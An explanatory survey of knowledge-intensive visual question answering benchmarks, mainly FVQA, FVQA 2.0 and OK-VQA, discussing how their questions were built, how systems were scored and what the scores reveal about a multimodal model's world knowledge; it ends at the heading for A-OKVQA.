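# How knowledge-intensive visual question answering benchmarks (OK-VQA, A-OKVQA, INFOSEEK) measure a multimodal model's world knowledge

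## Background: questions about images and what it means to hold knowledge

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image in words. For example, a system might receive a photograph and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?" and return a short answer. Knowledge-intensive VQA uses questions that require outside knowledge, meaning information that is in neither the image nor the question, such as who designed a building shown in a photograph. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, which are fixed tests with reference answers used to compare systems. OK-VQA, A-OKVQA and INFOSEEK are three widely used benchmarks of this kind. Treating a model's score on them as a measure of how much it knows about the world requires assumptions about the questions, the scoring and the models themselves.

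### The task and the models

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its present form. Online workers wrote 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and both questions and answers could take any wording. Almost nine in ten answers were a single word, which makes automatic scoring practical. In *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering*, Kuang, Xie and colleagues (2024) write the task as a function, A = f(Q, V), where Q is the question, V the visual input and A the answer. The formula has no separate term for world knowledge, so f must either contain the facts an answer requires or be able to retrieve them.

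The visual question answering systems of 2015 had little capacity for factual knowledge. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built turned the image and the question into two lists of numbers, multiplied them together and picked one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in its training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) argued in *FVQA* that a system that learns only from examples of images, questions and answers would need a prohibitive number of them to learn general background knowledge.

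Today's multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text, usually have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. An image encoder converts the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a small patch. A small connecting network then merges every two-by-two block of vectors into a single "visual token" sized to fit the third part, a large language model. In the previous Qwen generation, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, these visual tokens join the language model's input alongside the tokens for words. The language model, which writes the answer piece by piece, has already learned from a great deal of text. Most of the multimodal model's facts come from that text, including most of what it can say about the Eiffel Tower. The encoder and connecting network have to supply enough information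 for the language model to link a picture of the tower to what it has learned.

*Where to Connect?* (2026) distinguishes this design from an older one, used in Flamingo, in which the language model receives image information through extra "cross-attention" layers. According to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), some newer models, including Gemma4-12B, process visual input directly, without a separate encoder. In these models, seeing and remembering cannot be assigned to separate components, but answering a question still requires the same steps.

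### Why ordinary VQA tests little knowledge

Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise and name everything in the scene, using questions that "any human can easily answer" with the picture in view. The second condition kept out most specialist facts. Many of the resulting questions are about colours, counts and positions. Wang and colleagues give the typical example of counting the giraffes in a photograph, which requires no non-visual knowledge about giraffes.

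The same workers helped estimate how little knowledge the questions need. For each of 10,000 questions, ten workers named the youngest age group that could answer it. They chose ages three to four in 15.3% of judgements, five to eight in 39.7%, nine to twelve in 28.4%, teenagers in 11.2% and adults in 5.5%. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) used these annotations to argue for a new dataset, estimating that people aged ten or younger can answer more than 78% of the 10,000 questions. That figure lies between the 55% of judgements at eight or under and the 83% at twelve or under, because ten falls within the nine-to-twelve group.

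Agrawal and colleagues warn that the ages are only online workers' estimates of how old a person must be to answer, and nobody tested the questions on children. They trust the ordering of question types more than the ages themselves. Age is also an imperfect measure of outside knowledge. One of their examples of a commonsense question, "What sound does the pictured animal make?", requires a fact that no photograph contains, yet a four-year-old can answer it. So the check shows that the outside knowledge VQA requires is very common, not that VQA requires none.

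Other counts broadly agree. Only 18.14% of questions required common sense, according to at least six of the ten workers. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, put the share of questions needing "knowledge base-level" knowledge at zero. That is slightly too low, since the workers' adult group includes "How many calories are in this pizza?" Still, a model that recognizes images well and has the knowledge taught in primary school could do well on VQA, so a high score is weak evidence of anything more.

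### The steps behind an answer

Knowledge questions add work between seeing and answering. Marino and colleagues list what a system must do beyond understanding the image and the question: learn which knowledge is necessary, work out a query that will retrieve it, and turn what comes back into an answer. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, speak instead of recognising the image, understanding the question, recalling relevant knowledge and reasoning to an answer. Together the two accounts give a chain of five steps:

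1. See the object, which means picking out the thing that the question concerns from the rest of the picture.
2. Identify it, either as a kind of thing or as one particular thing with a name.
3. Recall a fact about it, or look one up.
4. Combine the fact with the image and the question.
5. Put the answer in words.

Questions about the same photograph can place very different demands on this chain. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced INFOSEEK, uses a picture of Dominus Flevit, a church in Jerusalem. To answer "What days might I most commonly go to this building?", the model has to find the building in the picture, recognize it as a Christian church, recall that such churches hold services on Sundays, and apply that fact to answer "Sunday". It doesn't need the church's name, and the same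 answer would fit many thousands of other churches.

Now suppose the question is "Which year was this building constructed?" The building is no harder to see than before, but the model must now recognise the particular church, because general knowledge about churches isn't enough to arrive at 1955. The building's style might narrow the date to a few decades. Once it has recognised the church, the model must know when it was constructed, distinguish that date from any others associated with the place, and give the answer as a year.

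A visual entity is a specific thing in a picture, such as a named church or a species of bird. Facts about the entity itself, such as a church's construction date, are fine-grained knowledge. Facts about the kind of thing it is are general knowledge, which Chen and colleagues call coarse-grained. A fine-grained question requires a model to identify the entity more exactly than a general question does, and to know a fact that appears in far fewer texts.

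The fact needed to answer a question can come from the model itself or from an outside source. Parametric knowledge is what a model stores in its trained weights, or parameters. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the corresponding test as whether a model can produce facts from its parameters alone. Retrieval means looking up text or images in an outside source and giving them to the model with the question. Chen and colleagues base INFOSEEK's two test conditions on this distinction. Under No-KB, the model receives the image and the question and must answer from its weights. Under With-KB, the system may also use a knowledge base of 100,000 Wikipedia entries. It first identifies the entry that matches the image, and a language model then answers using either the entry's name or the text of Wikipedia articles.

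Retrieval reduces how much a system must recall, but the system must still identify what the image shows. If it mistakes Dominus Flevit for another church, it will read the wrong article. When a system answers "1955" after reading the article, the answer is evidence that it can find and read a text. *Learning to Search* (2026) still separates models that answer directly from their parameters, and so depend on what their training data covered, from those that retrieve. A ranking that mixes the two does not measure parametric knowledge.

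### From answers to knowledge

Using a benchmark score to judge a model's knowledge means inferring that the model has the relevant knowledge when it answers correctly and lacks it when it answers incorrectly. The chain gives reasons to doubt both inferences.

A model can answer correctly without identifying what the photograph shows and recalling a fact about it. Without the photograph, it could still answer "Sunday" to the question about days, because few kinds of building have a customary day for visits. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) controls for this by pairing the question with an image that contains no information, such as random pixels. If the model still answers correctly, language alone was enough to guess the answer. Chen and colleagues note that a model can also answer some geographical questions from other visual clues, without knowing which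 building or mountain it is looking at. Where a test offers four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average.

Even when an answer does come from the weights, there is still the question of what counts as knowing a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often credit a language model with a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". The paper compares this practice with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, and requires a belief to cohere with the believer's other beliefs. Robert Nozick also requires a justification. A lucky guess fails both definitions, and an answer that changes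 with the wording plausibly does too. Benchmarks seldom check whether a model's answers are consistent. OK-VQA has 14,055 questions on 14,031 images, so it almost never asks two questions about the same picture.

A model can know the relevant fact and still answer wrongly, because an error at any step can produce a wrong answer. Asked for the date of a church in a picture, it may overlook the building, or mistake it for another church and correctly recall that church's date. To separate such errors from failures of recall, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) first has the model name the entity in the picture, and tests recall only if the name is correct.

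The last step can also fail. Chen and colleagues compare BLIP2, a multimodal model, with InstructBLIP, which is BLIP2 after further training on other question-answering datasets. Asked which body of water a mountain is in or next to, BLIP2 correctly answered "lake como", while InstructBLIP answered "lake". Both models use the same frozen language model, and the extra training changed only the connection between it and the image encoder, so InstructBLIP probably still held the fact. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra training data, which had less specific answers, taught InstructBLIP to answer vaguely.

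There is also a gap between storing a fact and being able to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this gap for text-only language models. A model answers each question q eight times, and g(q) is the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark as right or wrong. Each fact f is tested with two sets of questions. The set E contains two tasks that recreate the passage where the fact originally appeared, such as completing the original sentence. The set Q contains four direct questions, in two phrasings and two directions (which club hosted the first gig by the band Oasis, and which band played its first gig at that club).

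- The model *encodes* f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E.
- The model *knows* f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but they could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. The encoded share may well be lower for facts from more obscure sources, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. Even so, accuracy alone cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it stores but fails to recall.

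A single score can hide differences between models, as these invented numbers show. If a model identifies the building in 80% of photographs and recalls the date for half of the buildings it identifies, it answers 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the questions correctly. A second model that identifies only 50% of the buildings but recalls the date for 80% of those also scores 40%, although it has the better memory for buildings it recognises. If the questions had four options and the models guessed at random whenever they could not identify the building or recall its date, both scores would rise to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% with no gain in knowledge.

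### Four datasets compared

How exposed a benchmark is to these problems depends on where its questions come from and what form the answers take. FVQA is a closed-knowledge dataset, which means all its questions come from one fixed collection of facts. OK-VQA and A-OKVQA are open-domain, which means they don't fix a source of knowledge in advance. INFOSEEK's questions are about particular entities that have Wikipedia articles. In the last column, "direct" means the model writes its own answer, and "multiple choice" means it picks one from a list.

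| Dataset | Introduced by | Year | Questions | Source of the knowledge | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA | Wang and colleagues | 2016 | 5,826 | Fixed: facts from the databases DBpedia, ConceptNet and WebChild | Direct |
| OK-VQA | Marino and colleagues | 2019 | 14,055 | Open: no set source | Direct |
| A-OKVQA | Schwenk and colleagues | 2022 | 24,903 | Open: common sense and world knowledge | Multiple choice (four options) and direct |
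| INFOSEEK | Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 8,931 from human writers; about 1.35 million from templates | Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata | Direct |

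## FVQA: questions written from a fixed set of facts

The volunteers who wrote the questions in FVQA (fact-based VQA) chose a stored fact before writing each one, so the dataset records which piece of outside knowledge each question requires. OK-VQA, whose writers could draw on anything they knew, has no such record.

The same research group had already built a smaller dataset, KB-VQA, described in *Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015). Five people wrote its 2,402 questions about 700 photographs by filling in 23 templates, such as "When was the ⟨object⟩ introduced?". More than half of the questions (1,256) needed only the picture, 883 needed common sense, and 263 needed something like Wikipedia. The group's system, Ahab, turned each question into a query on DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Human judges marked 69.6%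 of its answers right, against 36.2% for a neural network trained on ordinary VQA and 92.0% for people. But Ahab parsed questions with the same 23 templates the question writers had used, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer freely worded questions.

### How the questions were written

For FVQA, Wang and colleagues dropped the templates and fixed the facts instead. They took 2,190 photographs from two standard collections, Microsoft COCO and ImageNet, and ran software over them to detect "visual concepts": 326 classes of object, 221 kinds of scene and 24 actions. They then linked these concepts to facts in three existing databases. Each fact is a triple, meaning two concepts joined by a relationship, such as (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). Thirty-eight volunteers wrote the questions through an online system, spending about a minute on each:

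1. The volunteer received an image with a list of visual concepts and picked one that related to the image, such as the cat.
2. The system displayed the stored facts about that concept as sentences. The volunteer picked one that was correct and relevant, such as the fact that cats can climb trees.
3. The volunteer wrote a question that required both the image and the fact, such as "Which animal in the image is able to climb trees?", and gave the answer. The answer had to be one of the two concepts in the fact.

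The chosen fact became the question's "supporting fact". *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) states that each question has exactly one supporting fact (h, r, t), where h and t are concepts and r is the relationship between them. The answer is either h or t, and at least one of them is visible in the image. In the cat question, the answer is h, the animal in the picture. In "What does the animal in the right of this image have as a part?", the animal is a snail and the answer is t, "shells".

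| Database | Knowledge used | Example | Facts available | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Categories | (Wii, Category, VideoGameConsole) | 35,152 | 817 |
| ConceptNet | Everyday uses, abilities, parts and places | (Lighthouse, UsedFor, SignalingDanger) | 119,721 | 4,652 |
| WebChild | Comparisons | (Giraffe, Taller, Rhino) | 38,576 | 357 |

The databases supplied 193,449 facts in all, and the 5,826 questions use 4,216 of them, about 2%. Almost everything in the fact base is general knowledge about kinds of things. DBpedia also contains dates and people's names, but FVQA took only its categories, so no question is about who designed a church or when it was built.

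Restricting answers to the two ends of a fact also excluded yes/no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues had three people check whether the questions needed outside knowledge. At least two agreed that common-sense knowledge was necessary for 97.6% of the questions. For more than 99% of those, they also judged that the supporting fact provided that knowledge.

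### Answering by query

The system that Wang and colleagues built for FVQA explicitly searches the fact base to answer questions such as "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?", asked about a picture of a cat and a dog.

A small neural network first classifies the question into one of 32 query types. Each type combines a relationship, a kind of visual concept (object, scene or action) and which end of the fact is the answer. The cat question has the type (CapableOf, Object, Image), where "Image" means the answer is the concept visible in the picture.

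The system then searches the whole fact base, not only the 4,216 facts behind the questions, for every fact (X, CapableOf, Y) in which X is an object detected in this picture. The resulting (X, Y) pairs include (Dog, Playing Frisbee), (Cat, Chasing Rats) and (Cat, Climbing Trees).

To choose between these facts, the system removes very common words from the question, which leaves "climb trees", and measures how many words each Y shares with what remains:

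s = |W_Y ∩ W_Q| / |W_Y ∪ W_Q|

W_Y is the set of words in Y and W_Q is the set of keywords from the question, both in normalised form. "Climbing Trees" has the same two words as the keywords, so s = 2/2 = 1. "Chasing Rats" and "Playing Frisbee" share no words with the keywords, so s = 0. The system picks the tree fact and answers "cat".

The system cannot use word overlap when the answer is the fact's other term rather than the visual concept, because the question does not contain the answer's words. It instead picks a visual concept, using cues such as "on the right" for objects and the detector's confidence for scenes and actions. If several facts match that concept, it ranks the possible answers by how often they occurred in the training data.

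Overlap also fails when the question and the fact use different words for the same thing. "Which animal could scramble up an oak?" shares no words with "Climbing Trees". *Straight to the Facts* (Narasimhan and Schwing, 2018) replaced the word count with a learned measure. It represents each fact as one vector and each question-image pair as another, and training moves the correct fact's vector closer to the question's than those of wrong facts. This raised accuracy by more than five percentage points over the earlier methods.

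### The original results

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference answer, ignoring differences such as singular versus plural. The conventional model in the table below was the strongest of their comparison systems. It learned to predict answers directly from the image and question, first on ordinary VQA data and then on FVQA, without using the fact base. The human participants could search books, Wikipedia and Google.

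| Percentage of first answers correct | All questions | Answer in the image (4,831) | Answer in the fact base (995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 43.14 | 49.93 | 11.61 |
| Query method | 56.91 | 66.32 | 12.39 |
| Query method, told the correct query type | 63.63 | 73.69 | 15.95 |
| People | 77.99 | 82.97 | 54.47 |

The query method's lead of almost 14 points comes nearly entirely from questions whose answer is in the picture. On these, the system only has to choose among the things it has detected, and it uses the fact to pick the right one. Even a network that received only the image answered 20.55% of all questions correctly, because naming a prominent object is often enough. A network that received only the question answered 10.45% correctly.

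The 995 remaining questions come closer to testing whether a system can supply a fact, and on these the query method beat the conventional model by less than one point. Telling the query method the correct query type raised its accuracy only to 15.95%. Strict text matching probably explains part of the low accuracy. For example, when asked "What can I do using this place?" about a kitchen, the system answered "cooking" and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "preparing food". People with access to a search engine also missed almost half of these questions, which suggests that many of them have several reasonable answers. These questions have little effect on the overall score because they make up only 17% of the dataset.

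The query method also sometimes reached the correct answer without choosing the fact marked as correct. Its first answer was correct for 56.91% of questions, but its first choice of supporting fact was correct for only 41.12%. It therefore used some other fact to reach the reference answer for at least 15.8% of all questions. Some of those other facts may also have been good reasons for the answer, since the dataset accepts only the one that the volunteer picked.

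### What a closed dataset can measure

For a system like this one, an FVQA score measures how well it finds a fact that is certain to be in a searchable database, in a known format. The score does not measure how the system would perform if the fact were missing or if nobody had told it where to look. Marino and colleagues mainly objected to this when they introduced OK-VQA. They wanted to test whether a system could retrieve facts from a source "that was not used to create the questions". They also argued that triples cannot adequately represent general knowledge. The history of an object or the reasons for an event, for instance, rarely fit into two concepts and a relationship.

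Schwenk and colleagues add that FVQA's questions are "fairly trivial once the knowledge is known" because the writers started from the fact. They also found that FVQA's questions were the most similar to one another among the seven datasets they compared. The average difference in meaning between pairs of questions was 0.62 for FVQA and 0.86 for A-OKVQA.

The criticism that FVQA's questions are trivial is serious for a test of reasoning, but less so for a test of knowledge. If a question is easy for anyone who knows the fact, a wrong answer is better evidence that the model lacks it. The limited range of facts is a more serious problem. FVQA covers a few thousand facts about common objects, scenes and actions, so it doesn't test more specific knowledge, such as when a particular cathedral was built.

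In FVQA's favour, the supporting fact makes it possible to see where an answer went wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted their system's failures in this way:

- **Detection.** Asked which animal can rest standing up, the system detected a person and a cart but missed the horse, and answered "people".
- **Understanding the question.** Asked which object chills food, it detected the refrigerator but looked for an IsA fact instead of a UsedFor fact, and answered "oven".
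- **Choosing the fact.** In the kitchen question above, it identified the place and the query type correctly but preferred a different fact from the reference one.

A dataset with only questions and answers would record all three simply as wrong. Marino and colleagues also accept that FVQA is useful for testing whether a system can use a knowledge base.

### FVQA 2.0

A fixed set of facts also makes it easy for a model to learn which answers are common. Lin, Wang and Byrne (2023) found in *FVQA 2.0* that half of the 1,129 possible answers cover over 90% of the original questions, and that 792 answers appear fewer than three times. When a question depended on a fact absent from the training data, systems often answered "person", the most frequent answer in the dataset.

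To test how much systems relied on such patterns, they generated new questions from the old ones and the stored facts. For example, they removed "storing liquid" from "What is used for storing liquid in this image?" to make a template. The fact base also records that bottles are used for holding water, so the template can become "What is used for holding water in this image?", with the same answer, "bottle". They call this type FixA because the answer stays fixed while the question changes. In the other type, FixQ, the question stays the same but the image and the correct answer change. People then removed faulty items, leaving 2,820 of the 3,805 generated questions. These rely on 1,671 facts that the original dataset had not used.

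Lin and colleagues tested four systems. Two are versions of RAVQA, which converts the image into text and passes it to a language model, one with facts retrieved from the database and one without. TRiG works similarly, with retrieval. ZS-F-VQA is a much smaller model that combines separate predictions about the answer, the relationship and the fact. The "source questions" in the table are the original test questions from which each round's new questions came, about 435 per round on average.

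| Percentage correct | Original test set | Source questions | New questions | New questions, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-F-VQA | 48.16 | 63.67 | 49.97 | 74.06 |
| TRiG | 64.94 | 81.67 | 68.86 | 79.79 |
| RAVQA without retrieval | 66.19 | 84.59 | 71.48 | 82.38 |
| RAVQA with retrieval | 69.56 | 87.52 | 76.91 | 85.05 |

Every system scored 10 to 14 points lower on the variants than on the source questions. The variants come from questions that the systems found easy, so they are no harder than the original test set as a whole. The drop shows that systems often answered a question correctly but failed on a close variant. They struggled most with FixQ questions. The RAVQA systems answered about 69% of these correctly, compared with about 88% of FixA questions, probably because they had learned to associate a question's wording with a particular answer.

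Lin and colleagues then also trained the models on automatically generated variants of the training questions. Scores on the new questions rose by 8 to 24 points, while scores on the original test set rose by less than one point. RAVQA without retrieval, for example, gained 11 points on the new questions but went only from 66.19% to 66.70% on the original test, which therefore did not detect the improvement. Some of the gain on the new questions may reflect practice with the generator's style of question, since the same method produced both the extra training data and the new test.

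RAVQA scored only about three points lower on the original test set without access to the fact base than with it, which also casts doubt on whether FVQA measures retrieval. Without the fact base, its language model must have answered most questions from what it had learned in training, whether from general text or from FVQA's own examples.

*KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 2,820 new questions and had another language model grade its answers against the reference answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.90 out of 100 on its own, 48.09 with a simple text search of the facts, and 60.40 with a system that combined facts with a structured description of the image. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, which used text matching. The fact base had only 1,767 links, so it probably held little beyond the facts the questions needed.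 Finding the right fact in it is much easier than finding it on the web.

Some recent papers use the abbreviation FVQA for a different dataset, FactualVQA. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) introduced it to train models to decide when to search the web. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on it and describes it as a sample from the broader INFOSEEK collection. Scores on FactualVQA don't measure performance on the fact-based questions described here.

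## OK-VQA: questions that need open-ended outside knowledge

The question writers for OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge VQA) started from a photograph rather than a stored fact, so their questions range much more widely than FVQA's. The dataset has no accompanying fact base.

### From 86,700 questions to 14,055

Marino and colleagues took random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that FVQA also used. As in the original VQA dataset, they asked crowd workers to write questions that would fool a "smart robot". They also told the workers to write questions that related to the image and required outside knowledge, and not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Five other workers then answered each question.

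Many of the 86,700 questions broke these rules. Some asked for simple counts, some had nothing to do with the picture, and some made no sense. After a manual check, 34,921 questions that seemed to require outside knowledge remained. In *Select, Substitute, Search* (2021), Jain, Kothyari and colleagues argued that some of these don't require it, and a corrected version, OK-VQA 2.0, followed.

Workers who saw a snowy scene often asked "What season is it?", so "winter" was by far the most common answer to that question. A model could learn to say "winter" whenever a question contained the word "season", without looking at the picture. To prevent this, Marino and colleagues next removed questions when the same answer was the annotators' top choice more than five times. They also removed questions on which the annotators did not agree at all. This left 9,009 questions for training and 5,046 for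 testing, about one in six of those originally written.

The limit on common answers makes guessing harder, but it also makes the dataset harder to learn from, because a model sees each answer only a few times. In *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept only the training questions whose main answer was among the 500 most frequent, which left 3,144 questions, or about six per answer. The other two-thirds of the training set have rarer answers.

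### What the questions ask about

Marino and colleagues had five workers assign each question to one of ten knowledge categories. Questions for which no category clearly got the most votes went into "Other", which holds 12% of the dataset.

| Category | Share | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 17% | What phylum does this animal belong to? | chordate |
| Vehicles and transportation | 16% | What sort of vehicle uses this item? | firetruck |
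| Cooking and food | 15% | What is the name of the object used to eat this food? | chopsticks |
| Sports and recreation | 12% | What is the sports position of the man in the orange shirt? | goalie |
| People and everyday life | 9% | Is this photo from the 50's or the 90's? | 50's |
| Objects, material and clothing | 8% | What is the material used to make the vessels in this picture? | copper |
| Geography, history, language and culture | 3% | What days might I most commonly go to this building? | Sunday |
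| Brands, companies and products | 3% | When was the soft drink company shown first created? | 1898 |
| Weather and climate | 3% | What is the warmest outdoor temperature at which this kind of weather can happen? | 32 degrees |
| Science and technology | 2% | How many chromosomes do these creatures have? | 23 |

Some questions need only common sense, such as what kind of cabinet is probably behind the mirrors in a picture (a medicine cabinet). Others need a specific historical fact. To name the American president associated with a stuffed bear, a system must know that toymakers named the teddy bear after Theodore Roosevelt following a hunting trip in 1902.

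The first four categories in the table make up 60% of the questions, while history, geography and science together make up about 5%, so a model could do badly on history and science and lose only a few points overall. The choice of photographs probably contributes to this imbalance. Marino and colleagues ran a scene classifier over the images, and it found all of its 365 kinds of scene except hunting lodges, mansions, movie theaters, ruins and volcanoes, several of which could prompt historical or geographical questions.

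### The 2019 baselines and ArticleNet

Marino and colleagues tested two leading VQA models of the time, MUTAN and BAN. Both combine features of the image with features of the question and then choose an answer from a fixed list. To give these models outside knowledge, the team built ArticleNet, which searches Wikipedia in several steps:

1. It collects words from the question, leaving out very common ones such as "the" and "what". It adds the labels that three image classifiers assign to the objects and scene in the picture.
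2. It turns every word and every pair of words into a search query. For a picture of elephants and the question "What musical instrument used to be made with parts from these animals?", the queries include "elephant parts" and "instrument elephant".
3. It takes the top Wikipedia article for each query, or around 100 articles per question.
4. From each article it keeps five sentences. It prefers those with the most distinct query words, then those with the most query words in total, then those that come earliest.
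5. A neural network estimates how likely each sentence is to contain the answer and how likely each word is to be the answer. Multiplying the two gives a score for each word.

On its own, ArticleNet answers with the highest-scoring word. In the combined systems, MUTAN or BAN also receives ArticleNet's internal representations of the 20 most promising sentences. When asked how many chromosomes the people in a photograph have, MUTAN alone answered "3". Combined with ArticleNet, which had found sentences mentioning 23 pairs and 46 chromosomes, it answered "23".

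The scores below are VQA accuracy, from 0 to 100, which gives an answer credit according to how many annotators gave the same one. Marino and colleagues counted each of the five annotations twice, to get the usual ten, and reduced words to their stems. The "simple network" is a basic neural network, and the question-only baseline is the same network without the image.

| System | Alone | With ArticleNet's sentences | Oracle |
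|---|---|---|---|
| ArticleNet | 5.28 | | |
| Question only | 14.93 | | |
| Simple network | 20.67 | | |
| BAN | 25.17 | 25.61 | 27.59 |
| MUTAN | 26.41 | 27.84 | 28.47 |

For each question, the oracle picks whichever answer, the VQA model's or ArticleNet's, better matches the annotators' answers. Even so, ArticleNet's answers add only about two points to MUTAN's score. The oracle, which Marino and colleagues call an upper bound, limits only what a system can gain by choosing between two finished answers. When MUTAN takes the retrieved sentences as input, it can produce an answer that neither system gave alone. On questions about brands, MUTAN with ArticleNet scored 23.95, above the oracle's 19.53.

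Retrieval also depended on what the image classifiers could identify. For the question "What type of hairstyle?" about a tennis player, the classifiers supplied words such as "person" and "tennis racket", which led to queries like "hairstyle tennis". The classifiers' words didn't describe the hair, so the search was unlikely to find the right text.

### Was knowledge the main difficulty?

The best system in the 2018 competition on ordinary VQA scored 72.41. Marino and colleagues took the much lower scores on OK-VQA as a sign that a sophisticated model was not enough and that systems needed information from outside the image. To test whether weak image features explained the low scores, they gave MUTAN features from three versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network. MUTAN scored 23.64 with the 18-layer version, 24.74 with 50 layers and 26.41 with 152 layers. Since better features helped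 only a little, they concluded that the difficulty was finding the relevant knowledge and reasoning with it.

This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. A deeper ResNet is better at recognising the categories it learned in training, but it doesn't learn the names of more brands or landmarks, so a model using any of the three may still fail to identify the thing in the picture. Jain and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. They marked the object that a system must identify in 2,640 OK-VQA questions, and object detectors trained on three large image collections missed it in 24.7% of cases, either through error or because they had no label for it. A system relying on those detectors would fail on these questions before it needed any outside knowledge.

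The comparison between MUTAN and the question-only baseline is also uneven, because the baseline is a simpler network. Adding the image to that simpler network raised its score by 5.7 points, while MUTAN with the weakest image features scored 8.7 points above the question-only baseline.

A shortage of training data better explains much of the low performance. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) counts about 582,000 usable training questions for the second version of VQA and 8,300 for OK-VQA. The paper also tests how much this matters, using a model with frozen image features and a fixed list of 5,971 answers. Trained only on OK-VQA, the model scored 22.1. In another run, it was first trained on millions of questions, such as "How many bears are laying on the ice?", that software had generated from captions of COCO photographs. After further training on OK-VQA, it scored 36.0.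 The image features and answer list were the same in both runs, and captions that describe what is visible contain little outside knowledge, so most of the 14-point gain probably came from learning to connect questions to pictures. Adding questions generated from web captions raised the score to 39.3, and some of those captions may have contained facts about the world.

*KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect with a model that processes image features and text together. The model scored 21.82 without pretraining on text and 29.26 when it started from BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. Further training on ordinary VQA questions, which need little specialist knowledge, raised the score to 37.10, so VQA training helped about as much as text training. The KRISP system added a network of stored facts, which raised the BERT-based model's score to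 32.31 before any VQA training. When the researchers scrambled the connections between the facts, the score fell to 30.15, so the facts themselves added about two points.

The fixed answer list was a smaller obstacle. MUTAN and BAN could choose only from the 2,000 most common training answers, but these cover 88.5% of the test set, so the list cannot explain scores below 30. Jain and colleagues report that only 48.9% of test answers appear in the training set, probably because they counted distinct answers, many of which are rare. A list does make answers harder to learn, because the model treats each one as a separate label and has to learn it from the few training questions that use it, even if it is an ordinary word.

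Some evidence suggests that knowledge mattered. *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge* (Lin and Byrne, 2022) trained T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, on OK-VQA's questions without the images. It scored 28.05, slightly more than MUTAN had scored with both the images and Wikipedia. Knowledge alone does not explain this gain, because earlier training on text supplies facts but also teaches a model to understand questions and guess plausible answers. Adding the names of objects detected in the picture then raised T5's score to 40.95. Both text and visual information helped a great deal, and we cannot tell from the low scores of 2019 which one the models lacked most.

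### What the missing facts make impossible to diagnose

OK-VQA gives a question, an image and a set of answers. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) points out that the dataset neither provides nor identifies the outside knowledge needed to answer the question. It also does not name the object that the question depends on or the text that supports the answer.

Researchers who want to test retrieval must therefore choose their own source. *Passage Retrieval for Outside-Knowledge Visual Question Answering* (Qu, Zamani and colleagues, 2021) searched 11 million Wikipedia passages. *Weakly-Supervised Visual-Retriever-Reader for Knowledge-based Question Answering* (2021) introduced a collection made for OK-VQA, partly so that others could compare systems fairly. When two systems search different collections, a difference in scores may come as much from the collections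 as from the systems.

Qu and colleagues count a retrieved passage as relevant if it contains the correct answer. Answers in OK-VQA average only 1.3 words, so a passage can easily contain the correct one by chance. For the chromosome question, a passage about a football player who wears number 23 would count as relevant.

Lin and Byrne showed that this measure can mislead. They trained one version of their retrieval system to favour passages that led the language model to the right answer, whether or not the passages contained it. This version retrieved at least one passage containing the answer for 77.67% of questions, compared with 81.25% for a version whose retriever they left unchanged. But its answers scored higher, at 52.98 against 51.22.

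They also tried to separate the questions that needed retrieval from those that did not by comparing their full system with a version that had no documents. The full system answered 58.72% of questions correctly. Both versions were correct on 41.97% of all questions, and only the full system was correct on the other 16.75%. Some of the questions that both versions answered correctly, such as "Is this television working?" about a broken set in a field, need no document. Others may need a fact that the language model already stores. OK-VQA has no labels that distinguish these two kinds.

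The same gap makes it hard to explain individual errors. One OK-VQA question shows a building and asks who owns it, with "Pope" and "Catholic Church" as the accepted answers. A model that names another owner may have failed to recognise the building, or may have recognised it without knowing who owns it. FVQA's supporting facts help to distinguish these errors.

Jain and colleagues added part of the missing information to 2,640 OK-VQA questions. For "What is this animal poached for?", they marked "this animal" as the words to replace and "elephant" as the replacement. A researcher can then test whether a system chooses the right words to replace, identifies the elephant and finds the answer to the rewritten question. The annotations cover less than a fifth of OK-VQA and don't include a source for the answer.

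## A-OKVQA: commonsense questions with answer options and written reasons

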